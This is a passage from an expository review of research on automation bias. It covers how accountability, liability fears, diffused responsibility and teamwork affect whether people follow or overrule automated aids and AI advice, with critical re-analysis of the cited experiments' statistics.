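In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer and colleagues came close to comparing an instruction with accountability in a hiring experiment. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played personnel managers. In each of two tasks, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. A dashboard rated how well each applicant suited the job.

The dashboard made three mistakes in each task. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated a third because it did not recognize an academic title. Participants could base their choice on the ratings on the first screen, but they had to open the applicants' individual pages to discover the mistakes. The software recorded which pages they opened.

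A control group learned only how to use the dashboard. A second group also learned that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third group instead learned that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

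| Averages in the first task | Control | Warned of errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |

The warning significantly increased the number of detailed pages people opened, but the responsibility instruction did not. In the second task, the warned group again opened more pages at the deepest level than the control group (2.3 against 1.2). The responsibility group opened 1.75, which was not significantly different from either group. Neither instruction significantly improved people's choices in either task.

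Kupfer and colleagues conclude that warning people about possible errors works but telling them about responsibility does not. The results of the first task only weakly support that contrast. The responsibility group opened 2.2 more detailed pages than the control group, with a 95% interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more, which includes the warning's effect of 6.9 pages. By a rough calculation, the difference between the warned group and the responsibility group was not significant either (p = 0.08). With about 30 people in each group, a difference had to be around 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected.

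Removing four people from the data before the analysis may also have hidden an effect. These people had been unusually quick in both tasks, and the researchers presumably doubted that they had taken part seriously. But someone who accepts the dashboard's ratings without opening anything is also very quick. If accountability works mainly by stopping people from skipping the checks altogether, the people removed could have been the ones who showed the effect.

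It is also unclear whether the third group felt accountable. Its members agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they "felt responsible for the selection decision due to the GDPR", the data protection law (3.5 against 2.6 in the control group, on a five-point scale). But only their instructions had mentioned that law, so they were very likely to score higher whether or not they felt accountable. Nobody had told them who would ask about their reasoning, or what would happen if their answers were poor. Participants in psychology experiments routinely fill in questionnaires, so "you will answer questions" may not have sounded like a demand to justify anything.

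One explanation Kupfer and colleagues take from earlier research is that people do better when responsible for the decision process but not when responsible for the outcome. This fits their own instructions poorly, because the third group had a duty to verify and expected questions about "the reasoning behind your selection decision", which is closer to process accountability. Their other suggestion is more convincing. Skitka and colleagues had found responsibility difficult to manipulate in a laboratory because participants expect the researchers to evaluate them anyway, so even the control group feels observed and added accountability has little room to improve performance.

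In the first task, people who opened more detailed pages tended to choose more suitable applicants, with a correlation of 0.49. Yet the warning led people to open more pages without significantly improving their choices. The correlation may partly arise because diligent people both read more and judge better. The task was also easy. Every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, so checking more pages could improve the choices only slightly.

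### When accountable people stop depending on the aid

The laboratory tasks described so far used aids with a single level of reliability. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied both reliability and accountability. Fifty-two students searched for targets in a simulated combat task, where a mistake could mean firing on their own side or failing to identify an enemy. Their aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The aid's reliability affected errors only among students who were not held accountable.

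If accountable people worked out each answer themselves, their error rate would not depend on the aid's reliability. But ignoring an aid reduces errors only if the person is more accurate than the aid. Suppose someone makes errors in 25% of cases when working alone, 40% when always following a less reliable aid, and 20% when always following a more reliable one. If accountability makes this person switch from always following the aid to ignoring it, errors fall by 15 percentage points with the less reliable aid and rise by five with the more reliable one.

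Accountability could therefore replace overreliance with the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla predicted that when people in accounting were highly accountable, advertising a good accuracy rate would increase their reliance on an algorithm less than their reliance on a human adviser. They reasoned that more accountable people examine advice more critically, so a high but imperfect accuracy rate draws their attention to the adviser's failures, and people tend to judge algorithms more harshly than humans for the same errors.

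To test this, the researchers varied whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm, whether participants knew its accuracy rate, and whether the decision concerned running the business or reporting its results. The reporting decisions served as the high-accountability condition. This makes the situations realistic, but the two kinds of decision also differ in other ways, so if participants treated an algorithm's advice differently in the reporting task, accountability would be only one possible reason.

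### Sharing staff with a computer

In all these experiments, people made decisions with advice from automation. Wilkins wanted to know whether accountability would also change how people cooperate with an automated partner. He noted that a researcher had been present as an authority figure in the earlier automation experiments, which could have made people more compliant for reasons unrelated to accountability. In his own experiment, he posed as an assistant who knew little about the study.

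He analysed the results of 40 participants, who played a 16-minute game in which they ran one hospital and a computer agent ran another. Each patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon. One hospital was quiet when the other was busy. Participants could lend staff to the agent, which lent staff back in a similar way.

Half the participants read that a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The other half heard that a broken hard drive had stopped data collection, and an unplugged drive lay beside the computer to make this believable. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) appears to report the same experiment, so the two accounts should count as one experiment.

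| Averages | Expected an interview | Believed nothing was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients treated by the participant | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

Participants who expected an interview lent about 50% more staff, treated slightly fewer patients themselves and allowed the agent to treat more. The total number of patients treated did not differ significantly. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from two fewer patients to five more. Wilkins tested 11 outcomes, and the differences in staff lent and in the participants' own patients would remain significant after a strict correction for that number of tests.

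The experiment is relevant to the goal-setting objection because the instruction mentioned "strategies" without naming a goal such as accuracy or generosity. The group that received it is therefore close to the "interview only" row in the earlier table, and its behaviour changed. But the comparison group expected no interview and also believed that nobody would ever see its results, so the difference may come from being recorded as well as from having to explain the results. A better comparison group would know that the computer was keeping a record but expect no questions.

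Wilkins interprets the extra sharing as greater engagement with the whole system. Participants may also have shared more because generosity is easy to defend in an interview. Tetlock's theory would predict this if they guessed that the expert valued cooperation. An engaged person would check a partner's bad advice, whereas someone who wanted to appear cooperative might accept it. The game can't distinguish these explanations because the agent never gave advice.

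Wilkins also asked participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. Those who expected an interview rated themselves at 5.55 on a seven-point scale and the others at 5.95, but the difference was not significant. He suggests that people who believed there was no record felt confident because nothing could contradict their account. Like the question about data protection law in the hiring experiment, this question gives no independent evidence of how accountable people felt. The groups' ratings of mental effort and the other kinds of workload did not differ significantly either.

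The experiments measured different things, and only some of them measured errors caused by an aid:

| Who was accountable | To whom | For what | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots (1998) | Researchers | Performance with automated aids | No significant effect |
| Non-pilots in a flight task (2000) | Researchers | Overall performance or accuracy | Fewer errors |
| Non-pilots in the same task (2000) | Researchers | Speed or tracking | Less checking than without accountability |
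| Students in a combat task (Shah and Bliss) | Researchers | Performance in a visual search | Errors no longer depended on the aid's reliability |
| Students in a hospital game (Wilkins) | A subject-matter expert | Their strategies | More staff lent, no clear change in total patients |
| Mostly students choosing applicants (Kupfer and colleagues) | Nobody named | Their reasoning and a legal duty to verify | No significant change in checking or choices |

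The 2000 experiment is thus the best evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, but it is also the one open to the goal-setting objection. All the experiments in the table were short, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effect of such instructions lasts. Someone who expects an interview in an hour may check everything, but an employee who has heard the same warning every morning for a year without ever being questioned has good reason to stop expecting it.

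### Advice that confirms a prejudice

People may also follow an aid selectively, when it agrees with what they already believe. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, call this selective adherence. It could lead to discrimination if an official accepts an algorithm's warning about a member of a disadvantaged group but disregards the same warning about someone else. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat had found signs of it in an earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants.

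A test for automation bias can miss selective adherence. Suppose an official follows 90% of wrong warnings about one group of applicants and 30% of those about another. If there are equally many wrong warnings about each group, the official follows 60% overall. A colleague who follows 60% of wrong warnings about each group has the same overall rate but does not treat one group worse.

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed an experiment to test whether accountability reduces the problem. It repeats the earlier study, but some participants, chosen at random, are told before they decide that they will be held accountable. Their conference abstract describes the design but gives no results.

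The timing of the announcement follows the general research on accountability, but people already hold their stereotypes when they arrive, so it may still come too late to make them more self-critical. Accountability could also make selective adherence worse if officials think their supervisor shares the stereotype, because they would find it easier to justify following a warning that fits it. An experiment could test this by varying what participants know about the supervisor's views.

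### Process and outcome accountability with AI advice

No completed experiment seems to have directly compared process accountability with outcome accountability among people who use an automated aid. Chang and colleagues compared the two in a long forecasting tournament, but their forecasters had no automated aid.

In a trial now under way, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) plan to have about 400 people predict product demand, most of them with advice from an AI. Some will be told that they are responsible for the AI's errors, and others that a separate analytics team is. The researchers will also vary what participants know about how the AI was developed and how reliable it is.

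Their main measure is the weight that people give to the advice:

Weight on advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

The letters stand for the initial, AI and final forecasts, as in the study of pathologists. Unlike that study's formula, this one gives a negative weight when people move away from the advice. If someone first predicts sales of 100 units, the AI predicts 140 and the final forecast is 90, the weight is −10 / 40, or −0.25. But Dharanikota and Ilango are considering limiting the weight to between 0 and 1, which would count moving away from the advice as ignoring it.

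The trial will also record how far each forecast is from the true demand. The weight alone can't show whether accountable people rely on advice more sensibly, because it doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. If making people responsible for the AI's errors lowers the weight they give its advice but makes their forecasts worse, they have become too reluctant to use it.

They plan a second experiment of about the same size to separate three elements often combined under "accountability": who is blamed for errors, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Blame resembles outcome accountability. Monitoring is not quite the same as process accountability, because someone can monitor a forecaster's accuracy without asking how the forecaster reached a figure.

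A direct comparison would give three groups the same AI advice, the same feedback and the same explanation of what good work looks like. The shared explanation would avoid repeating the goal-setting problem. One group would expect questions about how they checked the advice, another would expect questions about how many cases they got right, and the third would expect no questions. The researchers would also need to include some wrong advice and record which evidence people opened, to see whether people made any extra checks on the cases where the AI was wrong.

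## Blame, liability and responsibility shared with a machine

Having to answer for a decision can also discourage people from overruling an aid. A doctor who suspects that a recommended dose is wrong might still prescribe it, because following the hospital's software seems easier to defend in court than overruling it. This is defensive agreement. The argument that accountability produces it has three steps:

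1. People expect others to blame them for errors.
2. They expect more blame for an error they make against the aid's advice than for one they make by following it.
3. Agreeing is therefore the safer choice for them, even when they doubt the aid.

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two doses and thinks there is a 55% chance that the aid has recommended the wrong one. Following wrong advice would bring 50 units of blame, and overruling correct advice would bring 75. The expected blame is 0.55 × 50, or 27.5 units, for following the aid and 0.45 × 75, or about 34, for overruling it. The doctor can therefore expect less blame for following the aid, even though the other dose is more likely to be right.

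With these penalties, overruling the aid becomes safer once the chance that it is wrong passes 60%. The difference in blame therefore changes the decision only when the doctor's doubts are mild. Doubling both penalties would not move the 60% threshold, because it depends only on the ratio between them.

Many doctors expect to be blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview study about psychiatry, one physician said that a psychiatrist who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died. Others worried about their legal position if they departed from an AI's recommendation. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for bad outcomes involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

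### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the second step with a representative sample of US adults. Participants read about a doctor who consulted an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

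Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. Higher ratings mean people found the decision more reasonable.

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
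|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Participants judged the same dose, with the same harm, as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. In 2020, the AI's agreement raised reasonableness ratings by 1.22 points for either dose. Among US adults in 2023, it raised them by only 0.42 points, about a third as much.

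A doctor who has received advice can only accept or reject it. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all four groups rated accepting it as significantly more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended the high dose, accepting was rated slightly more reasonable in 2020 (5.09 against 4.55), but none of the later samples showed a significant difference. Doctors therefore have little legal reason to follow unusual advice, which is the kind they are most likely to doubt.

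Participants gave ratings rather than verdicts, and they heard no expert witnesses. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished the survey, mostly for failing comprehension questions. The final sample had 761 people who read about a doctor accepting the advice but only 595 who read about one rejecting it. The results still held when the researchers included everyone.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomized study in the journal NEJM AI that asked for something closer to a verdict. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. These are the results for the brain bleed:

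| What jurors learned about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI in the case) | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | nearly 75% |

A radiologist who missed the bleed was therefore about one and a half times as likely to lose the case when the AI had found it as when the AI had also missed it, the same ratio as in the example of the two doses.

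But a radiologist who agrees when the AI flags a bleed that isn't there may send the patient for an unnecessary scan, which is less likely to end in a lawsuit than a missed bleed. Fear of liability therefore gives radiologists a strong reason to accept the AI's flags, including false ones. It gives them much less reason to agree when the AI flags nothing, because half of the jurors still sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed.

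Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, says that people who know an AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. But telling jurors about the AI's errors also reduced blame when the radiologist had agreed with it. Publishing error rates may therefore lower liability in general without making it much safer to disagree.

Radiologists may also be able to protect themselves by reading a scan twice. In a 2026 follow-up described by Penn State, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had breached their duty when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. If radiologists know this, accountability could encourage them to look again instead of agreeing with the machine.

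The public does not judge every profession this way. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked 2,765 people about a judge who gave probation instead of prison to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. People blamed the judge about 9% more when an algorithm had recommended probation, and about 6% more when it had recommended prison, than when the judge had no advice. The two increases were not statistically distinguishable from each other, and neither appeared in a second study with a new sample.

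Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Some seem to have thought a judge who agreed with an algorithm was neglecting the duty to use their own judgement. The evidence therefore supports the second step well for doctors who reject standard care or overlook something an AI has found, but not for professionals in general.

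### Whether people agree for protection

The third step concerns what professionals do, which experiments on jurors can't show. The closest test is a small study by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists judged whether each of 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up scan, and read the same X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session, and in the other three they saw invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong. The experimenter told them before one of these three sessions that the AI's results would stay on file, and before another that the results would not be kept.

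| Errors on cases the AI got wrong | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary follow-ups after a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancers after a wrong "normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Radiologists accepted more false alarms when they thought the results would stay on file (p = 0.03). The difference for missed cancers was about as large but not significant (p = 0.13). The analysis included only five radiologists, so each session produced 40 decisions about false alarms and 20 about missed cancers. The differences amount to about two decisions on false alarms and one on missed cancers.

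Even if both differences are real, most of the harm occurred regardless of whether the radiologists expected the AI results to be kept. Wrong results raised unnecessary follow-ups by 29 percentage points when the radiologists expected the results not to be kept, and by another 5.5 points when they expected them to be kept. Fear of a lawsuit could matter more in a hospital, because these radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient could sue them.

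*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines real bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there already had an algorithm's prediction of whether each defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date. In June 2011, a new policy began recommending that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases.

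The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant's risk, so Albright suggests that it influenced their decisions by reducing their liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation. But the judges may simply have wanted to comply with the new policy. Ozer and colleagues also found that people do not blame judges less for following an algorithm, though Albright's argument depends on what judges expect. A lenient decision is not necessarily an error, so Albright's study doesn't show that judges followed bad advice.

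In the accounting experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues, members of the public stood in for managers and estimated the value of a house, either to decide whether to sell it or to report its value on a loan application. They then saw an estimate from an algorithm or a human estate agent and could revise their own. Without information about accuracy, participants relied on the algorithm more when reporting the value than when deciding whether to sell.

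In a further experiment, people preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly when their goal was objectivity than when it was accuracy. People who expect scrutiny may therefore choose an algorithm because it looks impartial. However, as the researchers had predicted, a high but imperfect accuracy rate in the loan task increased reliance on the algorithm less than reliance on the human. An algorithm may offer less protection from blame once its errors are visible.

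In *The Buck Stops There*, Stout, Dennis and Wells (2014) found that the more accountable their 94 business students felt, the more willing they were to let software book their travel to job interviews. The researchers had expected accountable people to prefer making decisions themselves. They suggest that the students saw the software as something to blame. However, the study measured intentions, and letting software make a booking is different from accepting advice that one believes to be wrong.

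There is therefore no direct evidence for the third step. To provide it, an experiment would have to record what people privately think of the advice and show that they are more likely to follow advice they doubt when they could be blamed for overruling it.

### Feeling less responsible

Someone who agrees with an aid defensively is worried about blame. An aid could also cause errors by making people feel they are no longer responsible for the outcome.

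In the 1999 flight experiment, participants who agreed more strongly on a questionnaire that the aid let people "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The experiment had only 39 people, so the data are compatible with correlations from about 0.14 to 0.66 for omission errors and from 0.43 to 0.81 for commission errors.

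Skitka also found that errors rose almost as strongly with the belief that the aid made responses more accurate (r = 0.44 and 0.59). People who liked the aid may have agreed with both kinds of statement, in which case beliefs about responsibility might not have had a separate effect. The wording about responsibility is also ambiguous, since participants may have meant that the aid watched the gauges for them, not that it would take the blame.

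Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the consequences of their actions. Her main example is a weapon that an operator redirects on a screen from more than a thousand miles away. She suggests that users may treat the computer as another member of the group and hand responsibility to it, much as people do with colleagues.

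Her evidence includes Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people were more willing to give what they believed were electric shocks when they couldn't see the victim. The experiments support the idea that distance matters, but a drone pilot who chooses every target alone is just as far away as one who follows a computer's recommendations. Testing whether the computer's advice adds to the buffer would require comparing these two kinds of pilot at the same distance.

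In a 2026 experiment, *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. Their ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 with low involvement to 3.87 with high involvement on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. But the scenarios with more AI involvement also gave the human less authority, so the lower ratings of the human's responsibility may have been reasonable. Participants didn't have to check anything, so the experiment can't show whether feeling less responsible makes people careless.

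People who use a system may also see their responsibility differently from those who judge them. In Douer and Meyer's (2020) *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, one person in each pair made decisions with an automated system while the other watched. Users tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations. Observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when judging the user's responsibility.

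When a system is far more capable than its user, the user may be right to feel that they contribute little. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may still blame users for errors that happened when users were right to trust the system. A person can therefore feel too little responsibility to check the system and still get most of the blame when it fails.

### Telling the two apart

An employer who knows only that a reviewer accepted a machine's wrong advice can't tell whether the reviewer was afraid to overrule the machine or had left the decision to it. The evidence the reviewer looked at gives a clue. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish people who follow an aid without consulting contrary evidence from those who follow it despite knowing of such evidence. They attribute the second behaviour to excessive trust, but these people may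 also be protecting themselves from blame.

A reviewer's confidential opinion helps to show whether they approved the aid's advice out of fear or trust. If they privately think the advice is wrong but approve it on record, trust can't be the reason. The employer could also change what happens to the advice after the decision.

| | Agreeing for protection | Leaving responsibility to the machine |
|---|---|---|
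| Evidence the person looks at | May be complete | Usually little |
| Private opinion of wrong advice | Often doubtful | Usually accepting, or none |
| Effect of keeping the advice off the record | Less agreement | Little change |
| Effect of promising not to punish well-reasoned overrules | Less agreement | Little change |

There is some evidence that people rarely accept advice they know is wrong when they have little to lose. In Reichenbach and colleagues' 2010 experiment, only one of the 11 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis knew that the readings contradicted it. Repeating the test with professionals who could face a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing would be more informative.

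A remedy for one of these problems can worsen the other. If reviewers have left responsibility to the machine, reminding them that they are accountable might help, as accountability for accuracy did in the 2000 flight experiment. If they are already afraid to disagree with the machine, a reminder that mentions only the risks of overruling it would make them agree more. An employer that doesn't know which problem it has could hold people equally responsible for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice. With equal penalties, the doctor in the two-dose example would be safest choosing the dose that is more likely to be right.

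## Teams and individuals working with the same aid

People can rely on a colleague to check a system, just as they can rely on a machine. An employer may add a second person to catch automation failures that the first might miss, but the benefit depends partly on how the two work. In joint monitoring, both watch the same system at the same time, as two pilots watch their instruments. In independent checking, each judges the case without knowing the other's answer, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram separately. In a group discussion, several people see the same advice and talk until they agree on one decision.

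### What a second person could add or take away

Two people have more chances than one to notice a problem. If each misses a share m of problems, and their misses are independent, they both miss a share m². Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, explain that engineers use the same principle for machines. If one component fails one time in 10, two independent ones fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000.

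Having other people present might also make people try harder. Skitka cites a 1920 experiment by Floyd Allport in which 93% of participants thought of more word associations with others present than alone. But the presence of others sometimes makes performance worse. The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that it strengthens whatever response is already dominant. If so, someone who usually watches the gauges would watch them more closely with a colleague present, but someone who usually obeys the aid might obey it more readily.

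A second person can also be a distraction or a reason to relax. Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. In a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, also cited by Skitka, people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen.

Two people may miss the same failures even when both work hard. Suppose each misses 10% of the failures that occur while the steering is easy and 50% of those that occur while it is difficult, and half the failures are of each kind. Each person then misses 30% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind, both people miss 1% of the failures during easy steering and 25% of those during difficult steering, or 13% overall, compared with 9% if their misses were fully independent. Shared trust in the aid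 has a similar effect, because both people are reassured when it gives no warning.

Someone who checks less because a partner is present may be making a sensible choice. In the earlier cost-benefit example, a check brought no net benefit once a colleague could be expected to catch half the errors. If both partners settle at that point, each checks five cases in eight and catches half the errors. Together they catch 75%, but one person checking every case would catch 80%, so they would do better to agree that one of them will check everything.

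### Student pilots and co-pilots

Skitka's report to NASA includes an experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. They used the same flight-monitoring program as the 1999 experiment, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the display while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters also varied the training, and only training about automation bias reduced commission errors.

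Crews of one or two people made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six, and 3.25 commission errors, also out of six. A second person made no significant difference to either. In their journal article on the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

Missing 1.85 of six events is a rate of about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, they would both miss the same event about 9.5% of the time, or 0.57 of the six.

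But the 1.85 combines people who worked alone with pairs, so it would understate the solo rate if the pairs had done better. The overall average would be the same if people working alone missed 43% of events (about 2.6) and pairs whose members erred independently missed 19% (0.43 × 0.43, or about 1.1 events). Given how much crews varied, that gap of 1.5 events would be about four standard errors, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected it. It could have missed a smaller benefit, since it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about one event. The data therefore rule out the full benefit expected if pair members erred independently, but they don't show that teams and individuals were equally error-prone.

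The co-pilots also had little chance to act as full second observers. They had to look away from the display to do the arithmetic. A co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red zone had to tell the pilot, who then had to press the button within the ten-second limit. When the aid gave a wrong directive, the pilot could obey it before the co-pilot had looked up. As Cymek and colleagues point out, the researchers did not measure each person's monitoring, so we can't tell whether the co-pilots made less effort, were too busy, or spoke too late.

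Researchers could separate these explanations by testing people alone, pairing them at random afterwards, and counting an event as caught if either person had responded. These artificial pairs would show how well two observers do when they can't distract or rely on each other. If real pairs did worse, working together would be the cause.

Mosier, Skitka and two co-workers studied 48 airline pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). This appears to be the simulation that Skitka describes as running in parallel with the student experiment. Automation bias remained a problem in these professional crews, who are trained to work together. Every pilot flew as part of a pair, so the study can't show how many errors the second pilot prevented. Cymek and colleagues cite it as further evidence that teams have no obvious advantage over individuals, but it can't support that conclusion without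 pilots flying alone for comparison. The 1998 experiment tested pilots individually, but any difference in results between the two experiments could come from the simulators, the events or the pilots.

### Two operators sharing a monitoring task

Researchers in Berlin ran studies that gave each person their own workstation, which removed the problem of who could respond. The first was *Human Redundancy in Automation Monitoring* (2007), by Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey. According to Cymek and colleagues, people who believed that a crewmate was sharing a monitoring task checked the automation significantly less than people who believed they were working alone, and were at higher risk of omission errors.

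Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same pattern among 46 people in a simulated chemical plant. One group worked alone, and a second believed that a crewmate was doing the same monitoring. A third believed this too, but expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report it back. The second group checked less than the other two and missed more of the unexpected automation failures, so expecting individual feedback reduced the effect of having a crewmate.

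Neither study compared the combined performance of two people with that of one. A partner who does less can still be useful. People working alone had checked so thoroughly that a pair could have done only slightly better.

Cymek and colleagues therefore counted how many cases each pair checked between them. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, had to order chemicals, change coolant and monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they clicked on two readings. They saw 144 cases in 48 minutes and had five seconds to start checking each one before it disappeared. Half worked alone. The others did the ordering and coolant tasks alone but shared the monitoring with a partner behind a screen, without talking. A case counted as checked by the pair if either member had opened both readings.

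The last two rows of the table are calculations of what independent pairs would have achieved, not results from the experiment.

| | Cases fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 |
| Person with a partner | 85 |
| Pair, counting checks by either member | 125 |
| Independent pair, each checking as often as a person alone | 137 |
| Independent pair, each checking as often as a person with a partner | 119 |

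People with a partner checked significantly less than people alone (p = 0.03). The shortfall from 137 to 125 seems to have come from this drop in individual checking rather than from partners checking the same cases, because the real pairs covered slightly more cases than independent pairs with the same individual rates would have.

Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person, because the pairs did not check significantly more cases than people working alone (p = 0.18). But their data are compatible with pairs checking anywhere from 6 fewer cases to 31 more. The researchers also seem to have counted each pair's score twice, once for each member, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The pairs clearly checked more for about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone began checking more and people with partners slightly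 less, until the pairs' advantage had almost disappeared.

The experimenters told the pairs that only their joint performance would count, which gave them a reason to rely on each other. The automation never failed, so the study could measure participants' checks of the automation but not whether they would miss a failure.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that included failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs together did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback after the experiment, they checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and pairs then did better than one person.

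A second observer usually still helps when each partner finds 25% fewer failures than a person working alone. If a person alone finds 80% of failures and each partner finds 60%, a pair whose misses are independent finds 84%. The pair loses its advantage only if the person alone finds at least 89%. The experiments may have detected no advantage because the people working alone were that good, because partners tended to miss the same failures, or because the experiments were too small to detect a modest advantage.

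Individual feedback helped, which suggests that people loaf partly because nobody can tell who did the work. Participants expected to see their results but apparently not to explain them, so they were not fully accountable in the sense defined earlier. An employer could similarly record each person's checks separately, though people could still open readings without comparing them.

### Groups that discuss an AI's advice

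Partners in the Berlin experiments couldn't talk, so they couldn't point out each other's mistakes. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether discussion helps. They recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw each defendant's age, criminal record and other details, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, and the rest formed 92 groups of two or three that had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

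| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups rejected less of the wrong advice than individuals did (p = 0.010) and accepted more of the correct advice (p = 0.009). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

The two effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was right in only 57% of the cases the researchers had prepared. In 100 such cases, a group would accept about seven more correct predictions than an individual and about six more wrong ones. Groups might do better than individuals with a more accurate aid. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the rates of acceptance stayed the same, a group would accept about 12 more correct predictions and one or two more wrong ones.

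The experiment had no groups without the AI. Some profiles may mislead people and the AI in the same way, and groups may settle on the obvious wrong answer more often than individuals even without advice. Part of the 15-point difference could therefore come from discussion rather than automation bias. Random assignment was also slightly imperfect, because 22 people who couldn't join a group worked alone instead.

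Judging from the chat logs, the AI seems to have gained influence in several ways. Its prediction was on the screen before the discussion started and appeared again in the chatroom's first message. Some groups opened by agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, and some members cited it to support their own view. Others used it as a tiebreaker, including one participant who wrote that since the group couldn't agree, they should "just go with the machine".

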